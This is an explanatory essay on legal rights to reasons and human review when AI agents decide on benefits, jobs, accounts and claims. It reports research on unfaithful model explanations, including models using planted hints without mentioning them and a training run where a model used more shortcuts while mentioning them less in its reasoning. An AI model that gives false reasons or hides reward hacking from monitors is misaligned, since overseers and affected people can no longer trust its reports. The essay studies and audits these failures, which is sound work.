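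The platform also has to give written reasons for such a decision by the day it takes effect, and provide a contact person with the training and authority to discuss the facts. If the driver asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated reply". If it has infringed the driver's rights, it must correct the decision or pay compensation. The staff who oversee its systems need the power to override them, and the platform can't punish them for doing that job. A similar rule would help a caseworker in a moral crumple zone. Courts can order the platform to hand over confidential evidence while protecting it from wider disclosure.

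These rules apply only to digital labour platforms, so they don't cover a worker in an ordinary shop, even if an agent runs the shop. The section on reasons and review also excludes "business users" as defined in another EU regulation, which has its own rules for them, and some self-employed drivers may fall into that group. The directive also doesn't specify how much thought the human must give a termination. The Amsterdam judges' scepticism about symbolic review will probably be useful on this point.

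The bigger problem for most drivers is that the directive is not yet national law. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to pass the necessary laws, and only four met that deadline, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had acted by 1 December. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with them in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. EU directives generally do not bind private companies until a country has passed its own law, so a driver in Germany or France can't yet sue a platform under this one and has to rely on the GDPR.

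### When an online platform closes an account

The Digital Services Act, an EU regulation that already applies directly in every member state, covers account closures by social networks, marketplaces and other services that host users' posts. If a service suspends an account because it considers the user's content illegal or against its terms, Article 17 requires it to give a clear and specific statement of reasons. The service must provide the facts it relied on, the legal or contractual rule and the ways to seek redress, and disclose whether it used automated means to make the decision. The statement must be precise enough, as far as reasonably possible, for the user to challenge the decision effectively.

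Platforms above a certain size must then accept complaints free of charge for at least six months. Article 20 bars them from deciding these complaints solely by automated means and requires qualified staff to supervise. A user who loses can go to an independent dispute body, though its decision does not bind the platform.

A marketplace can let an agent close a seller's account overnight, as long as people are involved when the seller complains. The Platform Work Directive requires human involvement earlier, when the account is closed. The large platforms impose millions of restrictions a day, so having a human decide each one is hardly realistic. But a seller who lives on the income from one shop may lose several weeks' sales before anyone looks at the complaint, much as a welfare recipient in *Goldberg* went without money while waiting for a hearing.

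### When a bank may not explain itself

British banks could traditionally close a current account with two months' notice and no reason. In 2023, for example, the private bank Coutts told the politician Nigel Farage that it was ending their relationship. Farage used his right of access to personal data to obtain internal documents, which showed that a committee had discussed his political views. A law firm's review later found that the bank had acted lawfully and mainly for commercial reasons, but had treated him badly. Without the documents, neither Farage nor the public could have argued about the bank's reasons.

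Under new rules, a bank that wants to end an open-ended contract made on or after 28 April 2026 normally has to give the customer 90 days' notice, a sufficiently detailed and specific explanation, and information about how to complain. The rules do not yet cover millions of people with older accounts. They also have exceptions, including for suspected serious crime and for explanations that would be unlawful.

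The Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 can make it unlawful for a bank to explain its decision to a customer. Bank staff who suspect money laundering have to report it. If they then tell the customer about the report, and this is likely to harm an investigation, they commit the offence of "tipping off", which carries up to two years in prison. The secrecy has a good purpose, since a launderer who learns of an investigation can move the money. But it also means that a bank may refuse to discuss a frozen account with an innocent customer.

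In *Shah v HSBC Private Bank*, the bank had delayed several payments for a customer, Jayesh Shah, and would not explain why. Shah blamed this silence for the seizure of his investments in Zimbabwe and claimed losses of more than $300 million. In 2010 the Court of Appeal held that HSBC would have to prove at trial that it had been suspicious, not just assert it. It proved this in 2012. The judge also found that the bank's contract with Shah implicitly allowed it to withhold information that might tip him off.

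The threshold for suspicion is low, but a person must actually hold the suspicion. HSBC won because the officer responsible for its reports had genuinely suspected Shah. If an AI agent flags a customer's transfers, freezes the account and files the report before anyone at the bank reads the case, it is unclear whether the bank had a suspicion in the legal sense. The bank could then lose its defence, whereas the absence of human thought helped the tax office in *Pintarich*.

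A bank can tip off a customer by giving no reason for closing an account. Suppose a bank closes 1,000 accounts in a year and has reported 100 of those customers. If it explains the other 900 closures, anyone who gets a letter without a reason can infer that they were reported. If it also withholds reasons from 400 customers it never reported, the chance that an unexplained letter means a report falls to 100 in 500, or 20%. But those 400 people then get no explanation, even though the bank could safely have given them one. The new duty to explain makes this problem worse, although the other exceptions mean that a missing reason does not prove the bank made a report.

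Some options are fairer than blanket silence. Before reporting a suspicion, staff can usually ask ordinary questions about a payment, and the customer may explain, for example, that a £4,000 payment was a daughter's rent deposit. This gives the customer a hearing without revealing the suspicion. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against British banks, can accept evidence in confidence, so someone outside the bank can check the bank's reasons even when the customer can't see them. Legislators could also require an explanation once disclosure could no longer harm an investigation, because the case for secrecy largely disappears at that point.

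The bank should keep suspicion reports away from any agent that chats with customers, because a persistent customer might get it to reveal one. It should never instruct the agent to make up a cover story, since the tipping-off offence can justify staying silent about a report but not giving a false reason.

### Rights that cover many kinds of decision

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to their personal data and, for automated decisions under Article 22, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The EU's Court of Justice held that Article 15 entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data.

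A complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. The agency might instead show her how much a change in her data would have changed the result. From such an explanation, the late worker could learn that three fewer late arrivals would have led to a warning, but not whether the employer should have excused those three. If the agency claimed a trade secret, it still had to show the information to a regulator or court, which would weigh the competing interests.

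These rights mainly help when no human had a real part in the decision, although *SCHUFA* extends them to a score that the final decision-maker relies on heavily. Britain has kept this limit but relaxed its restriction on solely automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main rules on such decisions took effect in February 2026, lets organisations use them more freely unless they involve sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must still tell the person about a significant decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention. The act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so a reviewer who merely clicks to approve should not count.

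Article 86 of the EU AI Act goes further in one respect, because it covers decisions an institution bases on a high-risk AI system's output even if a person makes the final choice. Someone who suffers a serious adverse effect can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes decisions to dismiss workers, eligibility for public benefits and credit scoring. But it exempts AI that detects financial fraud from the credit-scoring category, so the bank customer with the odd transfers would probably have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

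Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed to 2 December 2027 the rules that classify these uses as high-risk. The postponement does not mention Article 86 itself, but the article depends on that classification, so people probably can't rely on it before the later date.

The protections below apply only to people who meet each law's conditions.

| Law | Who has the right | Notice | Reasons | Human review | Appeal |
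|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Employees in California, from July 2027, if the employer relied primarily on an automated system | With the dismissal or discipline | None required; a description of the employee's data on request | Before the decision | None inside the company; the Labor Commissioner can investigate |
| Platform Work Directive | People working through platforms in the EU, once national law applies it | By the day the decision takes effect | In writing | A human must decide to suspend or terminate | Review by the platform, with a reply within two weeks |
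| Digital Services Act | Users of hosting services in the EU; small platforms need not handle complaints | When the restriction starts | Clear and specific | At the complaint stage | Free complaint for six months, then a non-binding outside ruling |
| UK bank closure rules | Customers with open-ended contracts made since 28 April 2026 | Normally 90 days | Specific, unless an exception applies | Not specified | Complaint to the bank, then the ombudsman |
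| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | People in the EU facing significant, solely automated decisions | That such decisions are in use | The procedure and principles applied, on request | On request, in most cases | Right to contest; regulator or court |
| UK data protection law | People in the UK facing significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | Logic involved, on request | On request | Right to contest; regulator or court |
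| AI Act, Article 86 | People seriously affected by decisions based on listed high-risk AI, probably from December 2027 | Under a separate article | AI's role and the decision's main elements, on request | None under this article | None under this article |

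## Whether an agent's stated reason is the real one

A law can require a benefits office to give reasons for a decision, but an office that let an AI agent decide may not know the real reasons. Its notice may cite a note about a pain clinic when the agent stopped the payments because of something else in the claimant's file.

### Grounds, justifications and rationales

The ground of a decision is the fact or rule that produced it. A justification is a fact or rule that would support the decision, whether or not it influenced it. An after-the-fact rationale is a reason someone composes after the decision is made. In the clinic case, the note is the ground, though a bad one, and the surgeon's letter, which the agent had not considered, is a justification. Lawyers who rely on that letter in court are offering an after-the-fact rationale, which the *Chenery* rule excludes.

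The actual reason for a good decision also justifies it. A rationale written afterward can be accurate, as when a caseworker decides on Monday, writes up the reasons on Friday and remembers them correctly.

Human officials can also give reasons other than the ones that led to their decisions. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, admitted in *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929) that he decided hard cases by hunch and worked out the legal reasoning afterwards. People can also be sincerely wrong about their reasons. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, cites an experiment in which people chose a face and researchers then handed them a picture of a different one. At most 26% noticed the swap, and the rest gave reasons for choosing the face they had been handed.

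When staff ask an agent about last month's refusal, the answer usually comes from a new run of the model, which has only the file and the log to go on. An official might misremember a decision, but was present when it was made. However, an office can have an agent decide the same case again with one fact changed, as often as it likes, to see whether the outcome changes, which it can't do with an official who remembers the case.

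### How a language model explains itself

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, it puts all the text so far through many layers of arithmetic, calculates how likely each possible next token is, and selects one. It writes "refused" this way, and then writes "because the claimant no longer attends the pain clinic" the same way. No step translates the arithmetic behind "refused" into English. The model learned from human writing and from training that rewards answers people like, so it tends to produce the sort of reason people would expect for such a refusal.

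The expected reason for a decision is often the real one, and a model can draw on its earlier internal calculations while it writes its explanation. But if someone pastes the file and the refusal into a new chat and asks for the reason, the model could give an equally fluent explanation even if the refusal had been decided by a coin toss.

The order of the explanation and the answer also matters. The prompt for the humanities grants told ChatGPT to begin with yes or no, so its rationale came after its answer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can influence the answer, so they are more likely to be the real reasoning than a rationale written afterward.

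Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its output. For faithfulness, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires that the written steps influenced the answer, that the answer depends on them, and that the account is complete and sound. A chain of thought can fail even the simplest of these requirements. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research by Boppana and colleagues in which models kept writing out their reasoning long after they had settled on an answer.

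The institution may not have the full chain of thought. According to Google's developer guide *Gemini thinking*, the company's models return only the final output by default, though developers can request summaries of the reasoning. Some reasoning may never appear as text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth" to work outside the usual step-by-step thinking.

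### Hints that models use but do not mention

Researchers can't easily read a model's real reason from its internal calculations, so they plant one and check whether it appears in the model's explanation. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions from two academic tests. When a hint had influenced a model's answer, they looked for an acknowledgment of it in the chain of thought.

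*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed account is not necessarily honest. Further training that rewarded correct answers made the models only modestly more faithful.

Young ran a similar experiment on 12 newer or comparable models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. For example, one hint was that a Stanford professor had given that answer, and another was that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the wrong answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

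These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment, almost double its result in Anthropic's, partly because Young's hints were more explicit. A second way of judging the same responses raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Young compared only one run with the hint to one without it, so some switches may have been random, in which case the hint had no influence for the model to acknowledge.

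The comparison between models' chains of thought and their final answers is more relevant to refusal letters, because a claimant receives the equivalent of the final answer. On a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its answers. Some answers may have left it out just to be brief. Even so, a benefits office could have the real reason for a refusal in its logs while the letter gives a different one.

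*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary questions without planted hints, which a real benefits file wouldn't contain either. For example, a model could give the same answer to two contradictory questions and argue for it differently each time. Models that think before answering were more faithful, but not fully.

There is also evidence that explanations are informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make predictions from short profiles, such as whether an employee would soon leave, and to explain them. Other models then guessed how each model would answer a slightly different case, first without its explanation and then with it. The measure was the share of wrong guesses that the explanation eliminated:

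(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, it eliminates 6 of every 20 errors, or 30%. The actual reductions ranged from 11% to 37%. Models' own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own workings.

But 5% to 15% of the explanations led every guessing model to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Someone who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt that the principle was the real reason.

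Explanations can also leave out important factors. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) at the bank BNY asked models to match invented clients with financial advisors and name the three client details that had mattered most. They then changed each detail in turn to measure its influence. In 57.6% of responses, a detail the model had not named had more effect than the least influential of the three it had named. A lender that asks an agent for its main reasons for refusing an applicant could likewise get a list that omits an important one.

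### A penalty that made a model less open

Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning can make its real reasons harder to find. In a small Google training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

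In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop, although one small run is not enough to estimate how large the effect would be elsewhere. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

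If a vendor penalises a personnel agent whenever its reasoning mentions sick leave, the agent may learn to stop mentioning sick leave but still count it against workers. It would be safer to test the agent on pairs of workers who differ only in their sick leave, and correct it when it treats them differently.

### Changing the fact and running the case again

The same idea gives an institution a way to check its refusals without relying on the agent's own account. In a counterfactual test, an auditor changes the fact that the notice cites and sees whether the result changes:

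1. Recreate the original case with the same file, instructions, model version and settings.
2. Change only the cited fact. If the claimant's income was $2,300 a month and the limit is $2,000, lower it to $1,700 on the form, the payslips and the bank statements, so that the file does not contradict itself.
3. Run the case again in a copy of the system that cannot send letters or stop payments. Do not show the agent its earlier decision.
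4. Record whether the agent now approves the claim.
5. Repeat the test on a sample of refusals that cite the same reason.

Suppose an auditor takes 200 refusals that cite excess income and reruns each claim with a lower income. The agent approves 150 of them, so income apparently made the difference in those cases. It refuses the other 50 again, which shows that excess income was not necessary for those refusals.

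A notice can leave out part of the reason even if changing the stated factor changes the result. If the agent enforces the income limit only against people from one neighbourhood, lowering the income on their applications will turn every refusal into an approval. The auditor has to change the address, which no notice mentions, to discover the selective enforcement.

An unchanged result does not prove that the notice was false either, because the claimant may have failed more than one rule. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes an invented family that applies for US public housing with too much in assets and a suitable home of its own, either of which disqualifies it. A model correctly explained that the family's assets were too high but didn't mention the home, so the family could reduce its assets, reapply and be refused again. In a simplified version of the US food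 assistance rules, 70% of the combinations of facts that led to refusal involved at least two independent reasons. Real applicants will not be spread evenly across those combinations, but the problem is unlikely to be rare.

The auditor can deal with this by testing the facts separately and together. For a claimant whose income and savings are both too high, there are four versions of the file:

| Income | Savings | Result if either is enough for refusal | Result if the agent ignores income |
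|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | Too high | Refused | Refused |
| Lowered | Too high | Refused | Refused |
| Too high | Lowered | Refused | Approved |
| Lowered | Lowered | Approved | Approved |

The basic test covers only the first two rows, where the results are identical. Only the version with high income and lowered savings can show whether high income alone is enough for a refusal.

Random variation is the other complication. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, so a single run cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the small, older model GPT-4o mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats, even on the setting meant to minimise randomness, though many of those outputs may have differed only in wording. *Beyond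 Reproducibility* (2026) found that small numerical differences between runs barely affect tokens the model is almost certain to choose or reject, but significantly affect those with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. The variation is therefore likely to matter most when the model's decision is close.

The auditor should run both the original and the altered file many times. If the agent refuses the original in 19 of 20 runs and the altered file in 2 of 20, income had a large effect. If the figures are 12 and 11, income had almost no effect and the refusal was close to a coin toss, so the agent could not truthfully give income as the reason.

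Editing a file can also change the result even if the edit is irrelevant. Rastogi tested this with small models that had rejected an option in a quiz because its profile lacked some fact, such as a date of death. In one set of runs, there were 25 cases where adding the missing fact made the model choose the option and adding an irrelevant sentence did not, and only 7 where the irrelevant sentence worked and the missing fact did not. But Rastogi's strongest result was that an irrelevant sentence had more effect when added to the rejected option's profile than to the profile of an option the model had not mentioned. An auditor should therefore also try an irrelevant edit in the same place, such as changing the employer's phone number on the payslip.

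Suppose the auditor applies these controls to the 50 refusals that did not change:

- In 10 cases, the agent approves the altered file in most repeated runs, so the first result was bad luck.
- In 20, income and savings are each enough for a refusal. The notice was true but incomplete.
- In 8, the agent ignores income and refuses because of savings. The notice gave the wrong reason.
- In 12, the agent still refuses after the auditor has corrected every fact that the rules count against the claimant. Something outside the rules is affecting the result.

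So 20 of the 200 notices failed to give the real reason, not 50. The auditor should start with the last 12 and also repeat the 150 cases that changed, since some of those changes could have been due to chance.

Asking the agent what would have changed its decision would be easier, but *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that models tend to propose much larger changes than necessary. An agent might tell the claimant that she would qualify with no income at all, which is true but useless. Even a tested figure can mislead. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) explains that a complex system may not behave as people expect above or below that figure. An agent might approve a claimant with an income of $1,900 and refuse one with an income of $1,800, so the auditor should try several values.

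### Making the reason binding

An institution could check an agent's reasons before it acts rather than afterwards, and let the agent act only if they pass. To stop a payment, the agent would have to name the rule, the facts and the passage in the file that supports each fact. A separate program would confirm that each passage exists and that the rule, applied to those facts, leads to a refusal. The program would let the agent stop the payment only if both checks passed, and would write the notice from the same record.

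This works well for an income limit, because an ordinary program can apply the rule. Young describes a similar method by Lyu and colleagues, called Faithful CoT, in which a model translates a question into computer code and running the code produces the answer, so the written steps are faithful by design. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) takes a related approach to random variation, allowing a model's outputs to vary as long as the differences do not affect the parts of the process that matter, such as whether a payment continues.

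The program can also check every other rule and list each one the claimant fails, which would prevent the incomplete notices in the auditor's sample. When Arunkumar V gave three small models the full list of reasons, about 95% of their explanations named enough facts that changing those facts in some way would reverse the refusal. The same models did much worse with an ordinary prompt.

But the program relies on the agent to read the file correctly. In the clinic case, the agent could quote a real note, record that the claimant's pain had improved and cite a rule that ends the benefit when a condition improves, and the program would accept all three.

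Checking that a stated reason is true does not show why the agent chose that person. If an agent refers only the better-paid late workers for dismissal, every stated reason will pass the check, because each of those workers was late. To find out whether pay affected the choice, the employer would have to compare the late workers the agent referred with those it did not, or rerun cases with only the pay changed.

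Loose standards such as "persistent" lateness are even harder, because an ordinary program cannot apply them. The institution could have a second model check the first one's reasoning, but two models from the same company may well make the same mistake.

An agent could also decide to refuse first and then look for a reason that will pass. If the program rejects one reason and lets the agent try another, an agent with a long rulebook will probably find something that fits. The institution should limit the number of attempts and keep a record of the rejected ones. If a refusal passed only after four unrelated reasons had failed, the agent probably found the reason after deciding to refuse.

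Requiring a reason first can also change the decision, sometimes for the worse. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), researchers asked models to choose between risky options while giving no explanation, a short one or a full mathematical one. Longer explanations often made the conversational models' choices less rational, while more than half of the reasoning models stayed stable. Choosing between gambles is not much like deciding benefit claims, but an office that adds this requirement should compare the agent's accuracy before and after.

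## Whether human review and appeal correct an agent's mistakes

An office can check every reason its agent gives and still stop the wrong person's payments, as in the clinic case. An official who read the file before the payments stopped might have caught the bad inference. If not, the claimant could have objected afterwards and persuaded someone to restore the payments.

Contestability is the affected person's practical ability to learn of a decision, challenge its grounds and get it changed. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) uses the word more widely, for AI systems that stay open to human intervention from their design onwards. By that definition, a system is also more contestable if an official can stop a refusal before it takes effect. The paper cites Sarra's argument that a "human in the loop" is not enough if that human and the affected person cannot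 exchange arguments about the case. By that standard, it would not be enough for an official to approve refusals without hearing from the claimants.

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to the general regulation of AI systems that most US proposals favoured. Contesting a decision brings in what the affected person knows, such as the fact that a clinic has closed.

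Human review before an agent acts and appeal afterward tend to fail for different reasons. A reviewer can prevent the harm but usually has no particular reason to doubt the agent's decision. An appeal comes from a claimant who has good reason to doubt it, but by then she has lost her income, and she has to do most of the work of the appeal herself.

### What reviewers do with a wrong recommendation

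Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it leads people to act on bad advice and to overlook problems the system failed to flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls these errors of commission and omission. An official who approves a refusal because of the clinic note makes an error of commission. The official makes an error of omission if the claimant's latest form is missing from the file and the official doesn't notice because the agent never mentioned it.

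The most relevant experiment for benefits involved 125 caseworkers at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (*LLMs in social services*, 2026) gave them 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. Some caseworkers answered alone, and others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers chose the suggestions in advance to set the chatbot's accuracy, which ranged from 53% to 100%.

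Caseworkers who saw the chatbot's suggestions got an average of 70% of the answers right, compared with 49% for those working alone. But on the questions used to study wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 38% with no suggestion to about 19% with a wrong one. On the easy questions it fell from 75% to 30%, which means wrong suggestions led many caseworkers to miss questions they would otherwise have got right. Caseworkers' impression of the chatbot's accuracy was almost unrelated to its real accuracy.

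Caseworkers also rejected good advice. Even when the chatbot was right at least 96% of the time, they answered only 76% of questions correctly. An official who reviews a very accurate agent can therefore approve its mistakes and also overrule it when it is right. However, these caseworkers had no case file to check and typically spent under 40 seconds on a question, so the results apply better to quick approvals than to reviews by an official who has the medical report and half an hour to read it.

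Experience offers reviewers some protection against being misled by AI errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI ratings. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the AI was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists managed 82.3% and 45.5%.

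Training people in AI doesn't guarantee that they will catch its mistakes either. A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's advice. Doctors offered advice with planted errors in three of six cases scored about 14 percentage points lower than those offered error-free advice.

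Reviewers can also adopt an AI system's biases. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés with simulated AI models whose recommendations favored candidates of certain races. HR Dive reported that when the bias was severe, people made slightly less biased decisions than the AI recommended, but still followed its recommendations about 90% of the time.

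In these studies the AI only gave advice, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which people had to approve an agent's actions. The company's programming agent asks permission before it runs a command, and 1,053 paid testers used it in a practice environment. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

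Anthropic published these figures to support replacing such approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers' own projects were also not at risk. But the decline over a session is a concern for any office where one official approves refusals all day.

Anthropic also found that users approve 97% of single requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most single commands are harmless, so the 97% doesn't prove that users are careless, but people may find it easier to judge a whole plan than its separate steps. A benefits official should probably review the proposed denial and the reasons for it, instead of separately approving requests to fetch a record, draft a letter and send it.

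In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. With the advice, they changed a correct judgment to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%) and corrected a mistake in another 29. Time pressure didn't make changes from correct to wrong more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

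### Green's case against human oversight rules

Many governments respond to the risks of AI by requiring a person to oversee it. Green (2021) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and concluded that they can do harm. Green argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require, yet the policies make faulty systems look safe enough to use and let agency leaders and vendors blame frontline workers when something goes wrong.

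An agency usually buys an algorithm because it expects the algorithm to predict better than its staff, but it then asks the same staff to spot the algorithm's mistakes. Spotting those mistakes can be harder than deciding the case from the start.

Green finds a similar contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider the score but not treat it as decisive, and upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. A court has no reason to use a score that can't change any sentence, but if the score can change one, the judge's freedom to ignore it is a weak safeguard, since people often don't realise how strongly such advice affects them.

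The shift of blame is clearest in a case from Detroit, where police arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the detectives had not chosen it, so they were in the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

Green would replace these rules with institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve the plan.

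Defenders of human review can reply that many of the experiments used unsuitable participants and tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did work that resembled their real jobs, the evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent.

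This is a good reply to the older experiments but a weaker one to the recent ones. The Pakistani doctors were diagnosing patients on paper, which is close to their job. The Los Angeles caseworkers were professionals too, although they said only about half the questions reflected situations they met day to day.

Whether review catches mistakes also depends on how it is done. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on bad advice if they had to decide before seeing it, and in which explanations helped when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem alone. In the clinic case, the official could read the medical notes, record a provisional view and only then see the agent's finding, which could link to the exact sentence about the clinic. Reviewing cases this way would take up much of the time the office hoped to save.

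Rejecting an agent's decision should also take an official no more effort than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra effort. An office makes agreement easier if officials can approve a refusal with one click but need a written justification and a supervisor's signature to reject it. It could instead require a sentence of reasons for either answer.

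Some regulators look at how often reviewers disagree with a system, but this is a poor measure of how well they review. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 refusals, of which 80 are wrong, and two officials each review them all and reject 8%. The first rejects exactly the 80 wrong ones, while the second picks 80 at random and would catch about six wrong ones and overturn about 74 correct ones.

An office could learn more by adapting Anthropic's test. It could occasionally give the official a refusal it knows to be wrong, record whether the official notices, and make sure the refusal never reaches a claimant. Green seems right to demand evidence, even if the reply about expertise is also right, because an office that relies on careful reviewers should be able to show that they catch mistakes. A legal duty to corroborate a decision, such as the one in California's SB 947, does not provide that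 evidence.

### Cigna's doctors and Medicare's AI pilot

The health insurer Cigna had qualified doctors who could refuse to approve a denial. Its program, PxDx, checked whether each test or procedure billed was for a diagnosis that Cigna accepted as grounds for it. If it wasn't, a Cigna doctor signed off on the denial. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

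The doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 claims, an average of 1.2 seconds each. At ten minutes each, the claims would have taken 50,000 hours. Economy for Everyone's *AI and Claims & Eligibility Systems* (2026) reports that the doctors approved denials in groups of about 50 without the patients' clinical records in front of them. At the average speed, a group took about one minute. Internal scorecards tracked how many claims the doctors got through.

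Cigna replied that PxDx sped up payment for routine, low-cost tests, and that nobody went without care because patients had already had the tests. Denying payment is different from refusing treatment, as Cigna said, but some patients still faced a bill. In a document ProPublica obtained, Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal. PxDx was a simple matching program, whereas an AI agent could read the clinical record before proposing a denial. But if the doctor still had only about a second to review each denial, the doctor's signature would mean no more than it did with PxDx.

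nH Predict is an algorithm that estimates how long patients will need care after they leave hospital. The dispute over it concerns how much an insurer's staff defer to its estimates. In November 2023, patients' families sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it had used the estimates to override doctors and cut off nursing home care. The patients were insured through Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of the US health program for older and disabled people. UnitedHealth says that the tool is only a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

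A Senate investigation found that the company's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities rose from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022. Economy for Everyone says nH Predict is a plausible main cause of the increase, but that nobody has independently confirmed this.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had stated in its insurance documents that clinical staff and doctors made the decisions, so the families can argue that the company broke its promise if an algorithm made them instead. The ruling did not settle how the company used the algorithm. To prove their claim, the families will need to show what the staff did with its estimates, and a signature on a denial is not enough to show that.

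Medicare has since begun using AI review in the part of the program that the government runs itself. Its WISeR pilot started in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI to help review requests for certain services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. Only a licensed clinician can refuse a request, and the provider can then resubmit it.

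The weak point is that Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for quality. A company can therefore earn money from a wrong refusal that nobody challenges, just as it does from a correct one. Clinicians may resist that financial pressure, but the public can't judge whether they do without knowing how long they spend on a case and how many of their refusals are wrong.

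### Making people prove the computer wrong

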